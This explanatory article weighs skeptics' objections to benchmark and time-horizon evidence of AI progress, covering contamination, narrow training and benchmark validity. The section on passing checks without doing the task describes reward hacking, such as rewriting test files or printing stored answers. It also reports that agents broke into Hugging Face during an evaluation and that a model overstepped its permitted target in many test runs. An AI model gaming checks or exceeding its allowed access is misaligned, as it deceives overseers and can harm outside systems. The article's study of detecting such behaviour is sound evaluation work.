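# Skeptical objections to benchmark and time-horizon evidence of rapid AI progress

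## How test scores became evidence of rapid AI progress, and who disputes it

Researchers and companies measure artificial intelligence (AI) mostly by giving it tests. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores on many benchmarks have climbed steeply in the 2020s, and forecasters, journalists and investors treat the climb as evidence that AI is advancing fast. A varied group of critics thinks the scores support much weaker conclusions. Much of their argument concerns one graph that the nonprofit METR published in March 2025.

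The makers of a benchmark collect tasks with checkable answers, such as exam questions in law or biology, or faults in a computer program. A script sends each task to the model, compares the reply with an answer key (or runs the repaired program to see whether it works), and calculates the share of successes. The method comes from machine learning research. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes how developers split their data in two, train on one part however they like, and compete on the other. Critics distrust this competition because of Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics that a statistic becomes a worse measure once people compete to raise it. Developers who chase one test for long enough may end up with models that fit the test and little else.

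Early tests of language models graded a single reply to a single question. Many newer ones test agents, which are models that work on a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or browser. A language model only produces text, so it needs surrounding software, called a scaffold or harness, to connect it to these tools. The scaffold presents the task, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the result. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance of time or text. The score measures the model and scaffold together, so a higher score may come from improvements to either one.

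A benchmark is saturated when the best models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. Enthusiasts read quick saturation as a sign of rapid progress, but it could also mean that the test was easy or that developers had trained their models for it.

### The METR graph

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model spends on it.

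In its 2025 announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled around every seven months over the previous six years. Extrapolating from this trend, METR projected that in under five years agents would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

The time-horizon results were easy to understand and extrapolate, which helps explain why they spread. Most benchmarks yield percentages, which mean little to outsiders and stop at 100. Time horizons are expressed in hours of work, a familiar unit, and the points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR's staff, considers them the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The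 AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI progress soon runs away from human control, called the measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. By February 2026, a Sky News report carried by Coast FM, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), described a technology world following each update intently and markets moving on small changes in AI assessments.

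The graph also has a saturation problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even an enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

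### The inference under attack

Anyone who concludes from a rising score that AI will soon do a large part of human work has to accept five claims.

1. The model has not seen the answers. If a benchmark's questions or answers sit in the data a model trained on, which researchers call contamination, a test of skill can become a test of memory.
2. The tasks stand for a wider ability. A high mark on programming exercises matters to most people only as a sign of programming skill, or of reasoning in general. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures.
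3. The choice of tests and results was fair. Companies that sell models also publish many of the scores, and anyone who runs fifty tests can advertise the best five.
4. The measurement of the trend is correct. For the time horizon this depends on the human baseline, the measured or estimated time a skilled person needs for each task, as much as on anything the models do.
5. Success on tests carries over to work. A benchmark task usually comes with clear instructions and an automatic check at the end. Most jobs offer neither.

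How many of these steps a person needs depends on their conclusion. Someone who claims only that models have become better at self-contained programming tasks can ignore the question of jobs. A forecast of mass automation needs all of them, plus the assumption that the trend will continue. A critic who refutes one step has therefore weakened the forecast but may not have affected the modest claim, a difference that both camps tend to overlook when they argue.

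### The skeptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, both of New York University, object mainly to generalizing from software tasks to all others. *The latest AI scaling graph* acknowledges that METR never claimed its result applied to tasks in general, but people who shared the graph on social media did. The critique also gives a reason to expect a difference between fields: developers can generate and check extra training data for programming far more easily than for most other kinds of thinking. A year later, when a new model set off another round of alarm, Marcus added in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that few things that double at first keep doubling. He also suspected that much of the recent gain came from code interpreters, verification and scaffolds, and less from bigger models. The source of the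 gain matters to his long-running dispute about how to build AI, but it matters less to an employer, who gets the model and its tools together.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a frequent co-author who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, question whether AI's performance on tests carries over to real work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that benchmarks track progress in methods, which people mistake for progress in applications. Their example is the bar exam, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of test takers (quoted in ayjay, *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). They argue that this result is weak evidence that it can practise law, because the exam emphasises recall of subject matter and neglects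 skills that are hard to measure with a standardised test. Both men reject the label "skeptic". In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that their view could count as skeptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, raises a more basic objection, that claims about what models can do extrapolate from finite sets of test items (Bender 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Bender regards talk of "reasoning" as unsupported until someone has a theory of how the system produces its correct answers, because the system models which words tend to follow which and the testers supply the interpretation. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-wrote with Bender the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for such systems, objects to the goal of artificial general intelligence itself.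 In Bender's summary, Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of that goal to a cluster of ideologies that rank people by intelligence and have roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

These arguments are strong against anyone who treats a score as a measure of "intelligence", a quantity nobody has defined well, but weaker against narrower claims. Whether a program runs after a model has repaired it is a matter of fact, whatever one thinks of the word "reasoning" or its history. Bender's objection does leave open whether the model could repair a program unlike any in the test.

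In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin, who writes the newsletter Arachne, criticizes how METR made its measurements. He says that METR used too few people to time the tasks, found them largely through its own professional network and paid them by the hour, and that many of the tasks were contrived or had solutions on the public internet. He concludes that nobody can salvage the graph and that readers should look for better information elsewhere. That conclusion seems too strong. A commenter on the article objected that poor evidence should still shift opinion somewhat, and asked Witkin for concrete predictions about how a better sample would differ.

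The technologist and author Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on METR's graph greatly exaggerate both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He compares the forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. However, some of the numbers he disputes were converted into hours from a separate index of benchmark scores, not measured by METR, so the conversion may account for part of the gap he finds.

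Several of these critics treat fear of AI and enthusiasm for it as the same mistake. If both rest on inflated measurements, correcting the measurements should reduce both. Witkin observes that people post the same graph to predict mass unemployment, human extinction or material abundance, and thinks it supports none of these predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor find that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

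This is partly right, because the expectation of very capable AI in the near future supports both the largest hopes and the largest fears. But some fears could come true even if the hopes don't. A business that hands its accounts to an agent needs it to be right nearly every time, while a criminal who uses one to probe computer systems can tolerate many failures. And some fears never depended on high scores, since Bender's own list of harms concerns systems that institutions adopt even though they work badly.

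### Those who answer them

METR acknowledges that its time-horizon measure has limits. On its reference page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean AI can automate all jobs, and describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explains why this difference is hard to remove. Developers train models extensively by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model whenever an automatic check finds its answer correct. Any task that a computer can grade can therefore become training material, so an evaluator would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers do to avoid overestimating real performance.

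METR defends the direction of the trend. Joel Becker, a member of its technical staff, told Sky News that the team was "increasingly nervous" about the precision of its published numbers, but also that progress appeared to be accelerating. These statements are compatible because imprecise measurements can still show clear growth, although establishing acceleration requires better measurements.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines scores from a range of benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, so that people can compare models over time even as individual tests saturate. The conversions that Naam criticises use this index. Pooling reduces the effect of any single benchmark's quirks, but it cannot remove a flaw that most of them share, such as the need for answers a computer can check. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026),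 Epoch's Greg Burnham defends benchmarking by arguing that a good benchmark provides evidence about more than whether AI can do one specific task.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, is the hardest organisation to place in either camp. It organised the 2023 public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But it also helped build the Remote Labor Index, which Marcus cites as a reason not to panic. The index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept.

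### Three claims that people confuse

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that AI is improving. Marcus writes that it is definitely getting better at some things, and Naam calls its present abilities impressive. Bender comes closest to denying it, but she calls claims about AI's abilities unsupported, which is different from saying that nothing has changed. Witkin judges the graph to be bad evidence of fast progress, which does not make it evidence of slow progress.

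Naam claims that AI is improving more slowly than the graphs suggest, which is harder to establish than people often assume. If every published time horizon were ten times too long, the models would be much weaker than advertised, but their horizons would still double on the published schedule. To show slower growth, a critic needs either comparable measurements from at least two dates or a reason to think that the error grows with the length of the task. Naam looks for such measurements in OpenAI's figures for June and October 2026, and Witkin tries to supply such a reason.

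Marcus and Davis also argue that AI may be improving quickly only at some things, chiefly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Refuting this would require gains in work that calls for judgment, rather than another record on a programming test. METR's November update includes some tasks of that kind, such as designing new AI evaluations, which METR's own staff grade, and Kapoor welcomed the change, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

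Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis is that people and organisations will take a long time to change how they work, however fast the technology advances, which is a different claim from any of the three. In November 2026 they restated it with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which describes advanced AI as transformative and human change as the bottleneck. Interest in the original essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor warned its new supporters that they might have misunderstood it. They wrote that a weak release did not support their view, just as a breakthrough the next day would not count against it.

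## Contamination: when test answers are in the training data

A model may have already seen the answers to a benchmark, because developers train language models on text copied in bulk from the web, where benchmark makers often publish their questions.

### How answers reach a model

The simplest form of contamination is a verbatim copy of the test in the training data. Benchmark makers post questions and answers online so that other people can rerun the test, a crawler collects the page, and a developer trains on it. Some makers add a canary string, a unique run of characters that lets developers find the file and remove it from their training data. This works only if developers search for the string and everyone who reposts the questions includes it.

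Paraphrased test questions are harder to catch than exact copies. Developers can delete training passages that share long runs of words with a test, but this filter misses questions that have been reworded or translated. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. It matched the scores of GPT-4, then the best model available, and the usual filters failed to detect the reworded questions. Such questions can also get into training data by accident. In February 2025 the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos searched the web for questions from a US mathematics contest held days earlier and found near-copies of several on public forums.

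Other benchmarks take their tasks from work that people have already finished in public. The repair of a software fault sits in the project's code and its release notes describe the change, so a model can learn the solution without ever meeting the benchmark. (Some of the tasks behind METR's graph have public solutions too.)

Finally, an agent may look up the answer during the test. This inflates the score as contamination does, though it isn't strictly contamination because the training data may be clean. Blocking internet access is not enough, because a copied software project can include a record of later changes, including the human fix. According to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI blocks network access when it runs that coding test and also deletes everything recorded after the original bug report.

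### What a leak does to a score

Suppose that a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and always gets those right, and that it solves each of the others with probability *p*. Its expected score is

*S* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

If *c* is 20% and *p* is 50%, the published score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. That is ten points higher than the share of such problems the model can solve.

| Share memorised (*c*) | Score if *p* = 50% | Score if *p* = 95% |
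|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 60% | 96% |
| 40% | 70% | 97% |
| 60% | 80% | 98% |

The middle column shows how leaked answers can look like progress. Suppose a company releases four models in a row with exactly the same skill, each trained on a newer copy of the web. As a benchmark ages, people discuss it, repost it and publish solutions, so *c* rises from one model to the next. Scores would rise by a steady ten points per release, even if nobody at the company cheated.

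The right-hand column matters just as much, though critics mention it less. A leak adds *c*(1 − *p*) to the score, so better models gain less from having seen the answers, and the leak helps most on questions the model could never have solved without it.

The formula can also be used to estimate *c*. The score on a new test of the same difficulty estimates *p*, and then *c* = (*S* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). This estimate is crude because models partly remember some things, and the most widely copied questions may be ones that the model would have solved anyway. But it shows roughly how large a leak would have to be to explain a given result.

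### Tests with fresh questions

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems of matching difficulty, called GSM1k, without help from AI. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new set. A fall from 60% to 52%, for instance, would imply that the model had memorised about a sixth of GSM8K. The models that could best reproduce the wording of GSM8K also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorisation was the cause.

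The leading models of the time showed almost no gap on GSM1k, which indicates that their high scores were roughly deserved. Their training data could still have contained many of the questions, though people often take the result to mean it was clean, because the formula predicts a tiny gap for any strong model, even a contaminated one.

A team at Apple led by Iman Mirzadeh altered old questions instead. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), they turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the altered versions, and the best barely changed. The researchers then added an irrelevant remark, such as that a few of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the small kiwis, and accuracy fell by as much as 65%. Skeptics have since cited this result as evidence that models only match patterns. It may be, for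 the models of 2024, but it is weak evidence of contamination, since a misleading remark makes a problem harder even for a model that has never seen the original.

Another approach is to sort questions by date. LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects programming contest problems and records when each was published, so a model's results can be compared on problems from before and after its training ended. One DeepSeek coding model did much worse on a popular site's problems published after August 2023 than on its earlier ones, which is hard to explain unless the model had been exposed to the earlier problems. Several other models showed no such drop.

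MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich, began running models on mathematics contests as soon as the questions came out. Its 2025 paper found strong signs of contamination in results on a popular 2024 contest, but the best models also did well on contests only days old. They did badly when they had to write full proofs, and none reached 25% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Models soon improved at this, and in July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

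### The case of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of contamination comes from a programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 faults from 12 open-source Python projects. For each fault, the model receives a user's report of the problem and the project's code from before the human repair, and has to change the code to fix it. A script then runs tests that the model is not shown. Some of them failed before the human repair and must now pass, while the rest passed both before and after it and must still pass.

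When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published the original SWE-bench in 2023, the best model solved about 2% of it. OpenAI then paid software engineers to remove unfair tasks, with three people reviewing each candidate, and released the selection as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33% of Verified. The highest score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, and in June *SWE-bench in 2026*, an article from the consultancy Digital Applied, reported 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

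Between those last two results, OpenAI stopped endorsing its own test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems. In 49, the hidden tests required a detail that the task didn't mention. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One such task described a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

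These faults make models look worse than they are and contamination makes them look better, but the two don't simply cancel out, because a model that has seen the human repair knows what the function is called. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, and in its written reasoning, the model noted that this parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software, as the release notes record.

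The auditors then had GPT-5 question three other models, each from a different company, over up to 15 turns to find out what each had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that a human programmer had added to fix a bug. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID number.

This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many, and OpenAI offers no estimate of *c*. OpenAI concludes that further gains on the test increasingly reflect exposure to it, which seems right for the period it discusses. The record had risen by six points, or 30 tasks, in six months, and GPT-5.2 alone had solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible for it. Memory could account for all of that rise, but it is a poor explanation of the earlier climb from 33% to 80.9%. For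 a model with GPT-4o's skill to make that climb by memory alone, *c* would have to go from zero to about 71%, or some 357 of the 500 tasks.

Claude Fable 5's June 2026 score of 95.0% also looks odd because a model that failed all 82 faulty problems could score at most 83.6%. Assuming it attempted all 500 tasks, Claude Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. A good programmer might guess some of the hidden names from the style of the surrounding code, but 57 problems seems like a lot to pass by guessing.

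In February, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it has since withdrawn that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that around 30% of the tasks in Pro are broken too. The best score on Pro's public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is more than the roughly 70% of tasks that OpenAI considers sound. Some of the excess may come from lax tests that accept incomplete fixes.

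Leaks seem to be a smaller problem in Pro. The February audit found a few, but no model could recite a complete repair. Pro also has private tasks drawn from companies' own code, which allow a rough check. According to Digital Applied, GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% on the public tasks and 43.4% on the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% and 47.1%. If both sets were equally hard, the formula would put *c* at about 28% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both figures are too high if companies' private code is harder to repair than public code, which seems likely. Either way, both models repaired more than 40% of the faults in code that was never on the public web.

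### Problems with no published answer

Cleaner benchmarks help, but defenders of AI progress now have a better reply: models have solved problems whose answers nobody had published.

In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 calculations from physicists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. Some came from contributors' private notes, but more often a contributor changed a problem from a recent paper so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right with web access and 46 without it, for under $3 per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46 both with and without web access. Each model was run only once in each setting, so differences of a few problems mean little.

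Chandra and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the answers leaked, because some of the physicists had used AI tools while working out their own solutions. But the leak would have to be very large to explain the score. A model that could solve half of these problems on its own would need to have seen the answers to 48 of them to score 49.

The grading also provides more direct evidence against contamination. The graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the contributors then found mistakes in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions, whereas a model reciting leaked solutions would have repeated the mistakes.

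Memory did play a part in these results. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialised papers, and most models did almost as well without web access, so they must have absorbed a great deal of the physics literature. In a physicist, this would count as knowing the field. By contrast, two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3, copied without understanding on a problem that required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Both had web access, and both used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

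Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, meaning work that uses known techniques to extend a known result. A skeptic could fairly argue that something close to each answer had already been published. That argument is harder to make about the open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026.

One of these concerns percolation, the study of how random connections join up. If each link in an infinite grid is open with the same fixed probability, an infinite connected cluster appears once that probability exceeds a critical value. Mathematicians had long believed that no such cluster exists exactly at the critical value, but they could prove it only in two dimensions and in high dimensions. The unproved cases included three dimensions. AI agents produced a proof for every dimension from two upwards.

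In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that become infinite. In November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

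No training data contained these proofs, because they did not exist. For them *c* is zero.

### How new the proofs are

In September 2026, Gebru and Bender argued in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, published in MIT Technology Review, that AI companies had oversold a run of achievements, and that the mathematical results looked less novel once specialists had examined them. They see talk of "superintelligence" as a way for companies to make their products seem powerful while avoiding responsibility for what those products do.

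They may well be right about the marketing, and a proof can settle an old question with mostly old methods, as human mathematicians' proofs often do. But contamination means that the answer was available to copy, and an unoriginal method doesn't show that it was. The article also appeared before the larger results of the autumn. In October OpenAI released hundreds more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

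The disputes over credit are stronger evidence against the claim that the AI worked alone. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent months on a little-explored approach to Navier–Stokes. According to Parolari (2026), in *¿Por qué arruinarías tu carrera?*, OpenAI heard rumours of his progress and set about 10,000 agents to work, which found a solution in 88 hours. OpenAI denies having seen Buckmaster's unpublished work, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* The president of Spain's Royal Mathematical Society told El Debate, in *Los matemáticos, ante la resolución del problema Navier-Stokes* (2026), that AI will always depend on people and that this was very obvious here. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed an open letter about how some AI companies were handling such results, Handley (2026) reported in *Las grandes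 mentes de las matemáticas alertan sobre la carrera*.

A rumour that somebody is close to a solution is useful because it suggests that the problem can be solved, and perhaps where to look. In the formula, such a hint raises *p* while leaving *c* at zero, so even a clean test can overstate what a model would do without help. The agents still had to find a proof, and they did.

Marcus makes a different objection, and a good one. The day after the October release, he pointed out in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, its training methods or how often the system failed. He wrote that the result might be a step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where a computer can check the answers. Nobody outside the company knows how many problems the system tried, so the list of solved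 problems doesn't give a success rate. The physics test does give one, though only on the 50 problems left after its makers discarded those that were too easy or too hard for AI. The proofs rule out a leak, which the physics test cannot do completely. Each kind of evidence makes up for the other's main weakness, so contamination is very unlikely to explain both.

### Where contamination still matters

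Contamination is still a good explanation for a difference of a few points between rival models on an old public test, for the final gains as scores approach 100%, and for part of the drop in scores when models are tested on private rather than public code. A score of 95% on SWE-bench Verified is therefore not a good reason to choose one programming model over another that scored 89%.

Contamination no longer works as a general explanation of rising scores. If scores had risen because models memorized answers, they would have gone up on old questions and stayed flat on new ones. But models that earned less than a quarter of the marks on a new olympiad in spring 2025 were followed, within about eighteen months, by models that prove conjectures. Mathematicians' worries have also changed. By October, *Una IA acaba de resolver problemas matemáticos que llevaban décadas abiertos* (Parolari, 2026)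 described a fear among researchers that science would lose the ability to understand what the machines discover.

None of this rules out Marcus's suspicion about Lean, because a model can be excellent at new problems that a computer can mark, and mediocre at everything else, even if no answers leaked.

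## Narrow training: whether high scores show general ability

Many critics think language models are like a student who has worked through years of past papers and can answer new exam questions well, but can't use the subject for anything else. Developers can produce this result without the test questions if they have plenty of similar practice material. The main training method of recent years also works best on the kind of task that benchmarks contain.

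### Training on tasks a computer can check

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote. Since late 2024 developers have added more and more reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which runs in a loop:

1. The developer collects problems that a program can mark, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a coding task with a set of tests.
2. The model makes several attempts at each problem and writes out its reasoning. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
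3. The program marks each attempt, usually with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the better attempts, and less likely to write what it wrote in the worse ones.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published one version of the method with its R1 model in January 2025. If *r* is the mark for an attempt, the software gives that attempt the weight

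*A* = (*r* − average mark) / (standard deviation of the marks)

where the average and standard deviation cover all the attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, no attempt beats the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore want problems at the edge of what a model can do. Benchmark makers want much the same thing. METR says that, like most of them, it mainly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two, so a good new test is not far from being a good new training set.

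The method suits mathematics and code because checking an answer is quick and easy and gives the same result every time. Legal briefs and lesson plans have no such check. An expert might need an hour to judge one, and training requires an enormous number of judgments. The consequences of a hiring decision may take years to show. Developers can use a second model to judge the work against a written list of criteria, but then the first model learns to produce whatever the second rates highly, even if the work is poor.

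In a METR note, Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's time-horizon paper, admits that anything a computer can grade can become training material. The note also gives evidence that ability is uneven. When METR applied its method to other fields, time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for tasks that require looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

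This is roughly the pattern that narrow training would produce, although Kwa attributes part of the gap on screen tasks to poor perception. Developers have since worked on that weakness. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% against 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and took about half as long per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A company that keeps finding weaknesses and training on them may end up with a broadly useful model, even if each round of training is narrow. This strategy works less well for tasks where nobody can write a good check of the model's work.

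### Passing the check without doing the task

Training of this kind strengthens whatever passes the check, which may not be what the developer wanted. If the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the check runs it on five lists, a model could write a program that recognises those five and prints stored answers. An agent with access to the test files could rewrite them so that everything passes. If the judge is another model, a confident tone may be enough. Researchers call these exploits reward hacking. Once one earns a reward, training makes it more likely next time, just as it would a genuine solution. Reward hacking can inflate a benchmark score directly, and a model that learned it in training may also do it in a test.

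To check for cheating, evaluators can hide some of the tests, keep the tests where the agent cannot edit them, and run the finished program on fresh inputs. They can read the records of successful runs, often using another model to flag suspicious ones. They can also set tasks that have no legitimate solution, so any pass must come from cheating.

OpenAI built a related test after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR investigated and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. In the new test, OpenAI gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, did so 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large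 improvement, but OpenAI designed the test itself. The test measures whether agents overstep their limits, so it provides little evidence about programs that pass their tests by printing stored answers.

### What a benchmark measures

Even when a model passes a test without cheating, it can be unclear what the test measures. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and "reasoning" in a language model raises the same difficulty. In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and three colleagues applied the idea to AI in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. They argued that researchers were similarly treating a few influential datasets as measures of general ability, even though any dataset is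 a limited collection that somebody made for a particular purpose.

A team led from the Oxford Internet Institute later checked how benchmark makers deal with this problem. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189 papers. A language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read those, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

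The reviewers split every benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, building on a definition from Raji's paper. For the arithmetic test GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the key. Construct validity depends on how well the task and metric represent the phenomenon.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
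|---|---|
| Definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Any evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Exact matching with an answer key, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, meaning that experts disagree about the term or have no clear definition of it. Much of the material was also chosen for convenience. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model can do well on it and still fail on larger numbers, which are hard for language models. A person who passed could probably handle the larger numbers with a calculator, so the same score means different things for a person and a model.

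These figures count weak practices, but a benchmark with no statistical tests can still rank models correctly. The review also stops at 2024 and gives obscure benchmarks the same weight as famous ones. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the review found that four in five benchmarks used exact matching, which is directly relevant to the concern about narrow training because tests that a computer can mark by comparing answers are the easiest to turn into practice material.

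### ARC-AGI, a test designed to resist preparation

François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, keeps the puzzles used for scoring private. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

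ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal, so it has to experiment. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with a human baseline, and 100% means that it finished every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

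The table draws on ARC Prize's *Results* page and separate reports, and on Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, for some of the standard-scaffold scores. The o3 figure comes from Chollet and colleagues' paper introducing ARC-AGI-2.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold | ARC-AGI-3, adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | – | – |
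| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

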